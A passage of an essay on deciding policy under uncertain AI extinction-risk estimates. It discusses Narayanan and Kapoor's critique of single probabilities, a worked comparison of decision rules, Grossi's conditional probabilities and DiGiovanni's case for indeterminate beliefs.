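The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a practical case against single numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. No comparable data exist for extinction caused by AI, so they consider the published probabilities guesses. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of that risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

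Track records also cannot show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Yet the second could be overestimating the risk of extinction by a factor of 10,000.

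They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should do good in that case too.

The reader has a point, because Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation is itself a decision rule, and it uses only the bottom of the range. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, the risk is between 0.25% and 12%, and a restriction would halve the risk but cause a loss of one unit. The restriction increases the expected loss if the risk is 0.25%, but reduces it from 12 units to 7 if the risk is 12%. Maximality allows either choice, the worst-case rule requires the restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's test rejects it.

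They also think restrictions would probably increase the risk. If the restriction might raise the risk by half instead of halving it, the worst case under the restriction becomes a loss of 19 units, and the worst-case rule rejects it too. The range of possible effects of the policy therefore matters as much as the range of probabilities for a catastrophe, and people have even less evidence about the effects.

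Grossi doubts that one can give even a range when the list of ways to survive may be incomplete, so he suggests giving only conditional probabilities. For example, one could say that the probability of destruction is 6.25% if the list is complete, and leave open how likely it is to be complete. Unlisted ways might also affect the listed ones, so he expects the probability for each layer to need the same condition.

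Anthony DiGiovanni argues for indeterminate beliefs more generally in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He asks whether, for any two outcomes, we should always judge one more likely or both equally likely. If not, he thinks we may be clueless about how our actions affect the distant future. Suppose a donor cares about everyone who will ever live, and the expected long-term effects of every charity range from very bad to very good. Under maximality, she may have no reason to prefer preventing malaria to granting the wishes of sick children. She could rank the two charities with a single distribution, but the ranking might change with a slightly different one.
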